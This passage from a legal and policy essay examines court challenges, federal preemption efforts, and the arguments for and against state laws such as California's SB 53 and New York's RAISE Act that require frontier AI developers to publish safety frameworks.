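State courts differ a good deal on delegation. California courts generally ask whether the legislature settled the basic policy and provided safeguards against abuse. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's supreme court accepted a proposed rule that the city of Alhambra pay its firefighters at least the average of what Los Angeles city and county paid theirs. Alhambra would have had no control over those wages, but the two employers had their own reasons not to set them too high.

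Texas is stricter. In a 1997 case about a private foundation that charged cotton growers to fund the killing of boll weevils, its supreme court adopted eight factors for judging delegations to private bodies. They include whether a public agency can review the private body's decisions and whether that body has a financial interest that conflicts with its public role. A law like SB 53 would do poorly on both, although Texas judges might decide that a company regulating only itself isn't exercising public power.

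### Whether the state can make developers publish

A free-speech challenge is probably a bigger threat to SB 53. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells, such as ingredients, but much stricter when the state requires opinions on controversial subjects.

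*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a disclosure law can fail under the First Amendment. California had required large social media companies to send the Attorney General a report twice a year, for publication, on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued. A federal appeals court held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment, because deciding whether a post counts as hate speech or disinformation means taking a position on a political dispute. It rejected the state's argument that the reports only told users about the company's existing policies. The court suggested that the state could have asked companies whether they moderated a category without making them define it. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

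A developer could argue that SB 53 does much the same. The law requires it to describe its approach to "catastrophic risk" as the state defines the term, although experts disagree about how likely such risks are and Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the term in a different sense. A company that considers loss of control unrealistic must still publish how it manages that risk.

The same appeals court had decided an even more similar case, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a few weeks earlier. It concerned a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment too, even though the reports were confidential. SB 53 might therefore still violate the First Amendment if California had developers send their frameworks to an official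 instead of publishing them.

The state's best reply is that SB 53 concerns the dangers of a product, not the merits of what people say online. A developer that describes how it protects model weights, or how long it tests a model's hacking ability, is describing its own conduct. This argument is strong for cyberattacks and loss of control. It is a little weaker for biological weapons, because the danger there comes partly from the information in a model's answers, and the usual safeguard is to block those answers. Even so, a court would probably distinguish instructions for making a virus from a disputed opinion about vaccines.

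The law's vagueness makes it easier to defend in court. Developers choose their own thresholds and wording, so they have less reason to complain that the state is dictating what they say. New York's requirement to describe everything "in detail" strengthens that complaint. A legislature that wanted strict precautions might face less legal risk by requiring the precautions themselves than by requiring companies to write about them at length.

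If a court struck down only the duty to publish, developers in California might still have to write and follow a framework, but the Attorney General would have no routine way to see it. New York's new office could try to require developers to submit theirs.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court. The largest developers have little interest in suing, since Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI has asked California to make it stricter. Elon Musk's xAI is a more likely challenger. It sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It claimed, among other things, that the law's disclosure duties compelled speech.

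### The federal effort to displace state laws

Congress could make all these questions less important by overriding state laws with a federal one, which is called preemption. So far it has refused. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department created the task force in January. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force could challenge state laws on the grounds that they conflict with existing federal regulations, unconstitutionally regulate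 interstate commerce, or are otherwise illegal.

The Justice Department's task force has to persuade a judge to block a state law, because it can't cancel one itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts this with airline prices and car emissions, where Congress itself barred or restricted state rules. The argument about interstate commerce became harder to win after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *National Pork Producers v. Ross*. The Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

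The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the California and New York laws could be "prime targets" for the federal government, but the government challenged Colorado's law first. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit two weeks after it was filed and argued that Colorado's law would lead companies to discriminate by race and sex. No court ruled on that argument. On 14 May, Colorado's governor signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

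Political pressure worked faster in Utah, where Republican legislator Doug Fiefia had proposed a law much like SB 53. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a house committee without dissent, but it died in the senate, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one and plans to reintroduce the bill.

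In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. In a policy statement, an agency explains to companies how it interprets the law, but judges don't have to agree.

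The FRONTIER Act could displace the state frontier laws outright. As introduced in July, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and similar state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, expected the California, New York and Illinois laws to be "federalized". The bill exempts laws that apply to businesses generally, so California could probably still sue a developer for deception or public nuisance, as it has sued OpenAI.

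Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan, a Democrat, published an outline under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Senate will have 56 Democrats, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and the president can veto any bill that passes. So a federal law will probably need support from both people who want fewer state rules and people who want stricter ones.

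A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but its definition, like California's, would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. If a federal law allowed a week but covered incidents of that kind, New York's law would have the stricter deadline but the narrower scope, and a court might have to combine New York's deadline with the federal definition.

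The industry's main argument for a single rule is that complying with many different ones is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. The argument may be strong for the 131 state AI laws that the group counted in 2025, but it is much weaker for the frontier laws, because three states have enacted nearly the same text and a developer can publish one framework for all of them.

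Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate that month in which Fiefia accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### The case that publication raises standards

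Some people who disagree about AI regulation agree on disclosure. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI over its approach to safety, co-wrote an article for *Time* in October 2024. They wanted protection for whistleblowers, and wanted developers to disclose new capabilities and their arguments that a model is safe. The public could then examine decisions that a few companies were making in private.

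Publication lets outsiders check developers without the state paying for it. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its system card and found a discrepancy that no official had pointed out. Graders can rank companies, and employees can tell when a manager is breaking a written rule.

Investors may matter more than customers because they can sue. A company that lies about its safety testing while raising money risks a securities fraud claim, and the damages could be far larger than a $1 million fine. But American courts often dismiss such claims when the statement was too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a claim based on an insurer's statements about its commitment to compliance and integrity. Investors can therefore enforce a precise promise much more easily than a vague one.

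Legislators can also build on what companies have published. California's law made a voluntary practice mandatory, and within a year Illinois had also required an outside audit.

The evidence on disclosure in other fields is mixed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 per cent. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and concluded that the fall in illness came from the end of a salmonella outbreak. The restaurants may have learned to score better without making their food safer, and AI developers could likewise learn to look better in their disclosures without making their models safer.

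Cary Coglianese, who helped develop the theory of management-based regulation, applies it to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). He and Colton Crum argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules. They compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom of movement but protects passers-by only if someone holds it. Their argument supports having developers write frameworks, but it is poor support for SB 53, which assigns nobody to review them.

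### The case that publication legitimises weak standards

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. Many adopted written policies and complaint procedures, some of which did little to prevent discrimination. She argued in *Working Law* (2016) that judges came to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, so employers had in effect helped to define compliance. In 2003 the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec similarly argued that many corporate compliance programmes were cosmetic and mainly served to reduce companies' liability.

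The same could happen with AI. If Bexley's model contributes to an attack, its lawyers will tell the jury that Bexley published a framework, followed it and obeyed every AI safety law in the country. The jury could still find Bexley negligent, as the court did with the tug owners, but the company would be in a better position than if no such law existed. Its compliance might also reassure customers. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, raised a related worry that relying on audits could strengthen the companies the audits were supposed to check.

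Disclosure requirements can also replace stricter rules, as they did when California and New York gave up on banning unreasonably risky releases. Colorado's original law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the law that replaced it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In each state, politicians who faced strong opposition to a substantive duty could pass a disclosure law and still claim to have acted.

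That doesn't prove that disclosure laws prevented stricter ones. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 when the legislature turned to SB 53, so the alternative in California may well have been no law. New York is the better example for critics, because its ban had passed the legislature. According to DWT, Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but the version that replaced it leaves even more for developers to specify.
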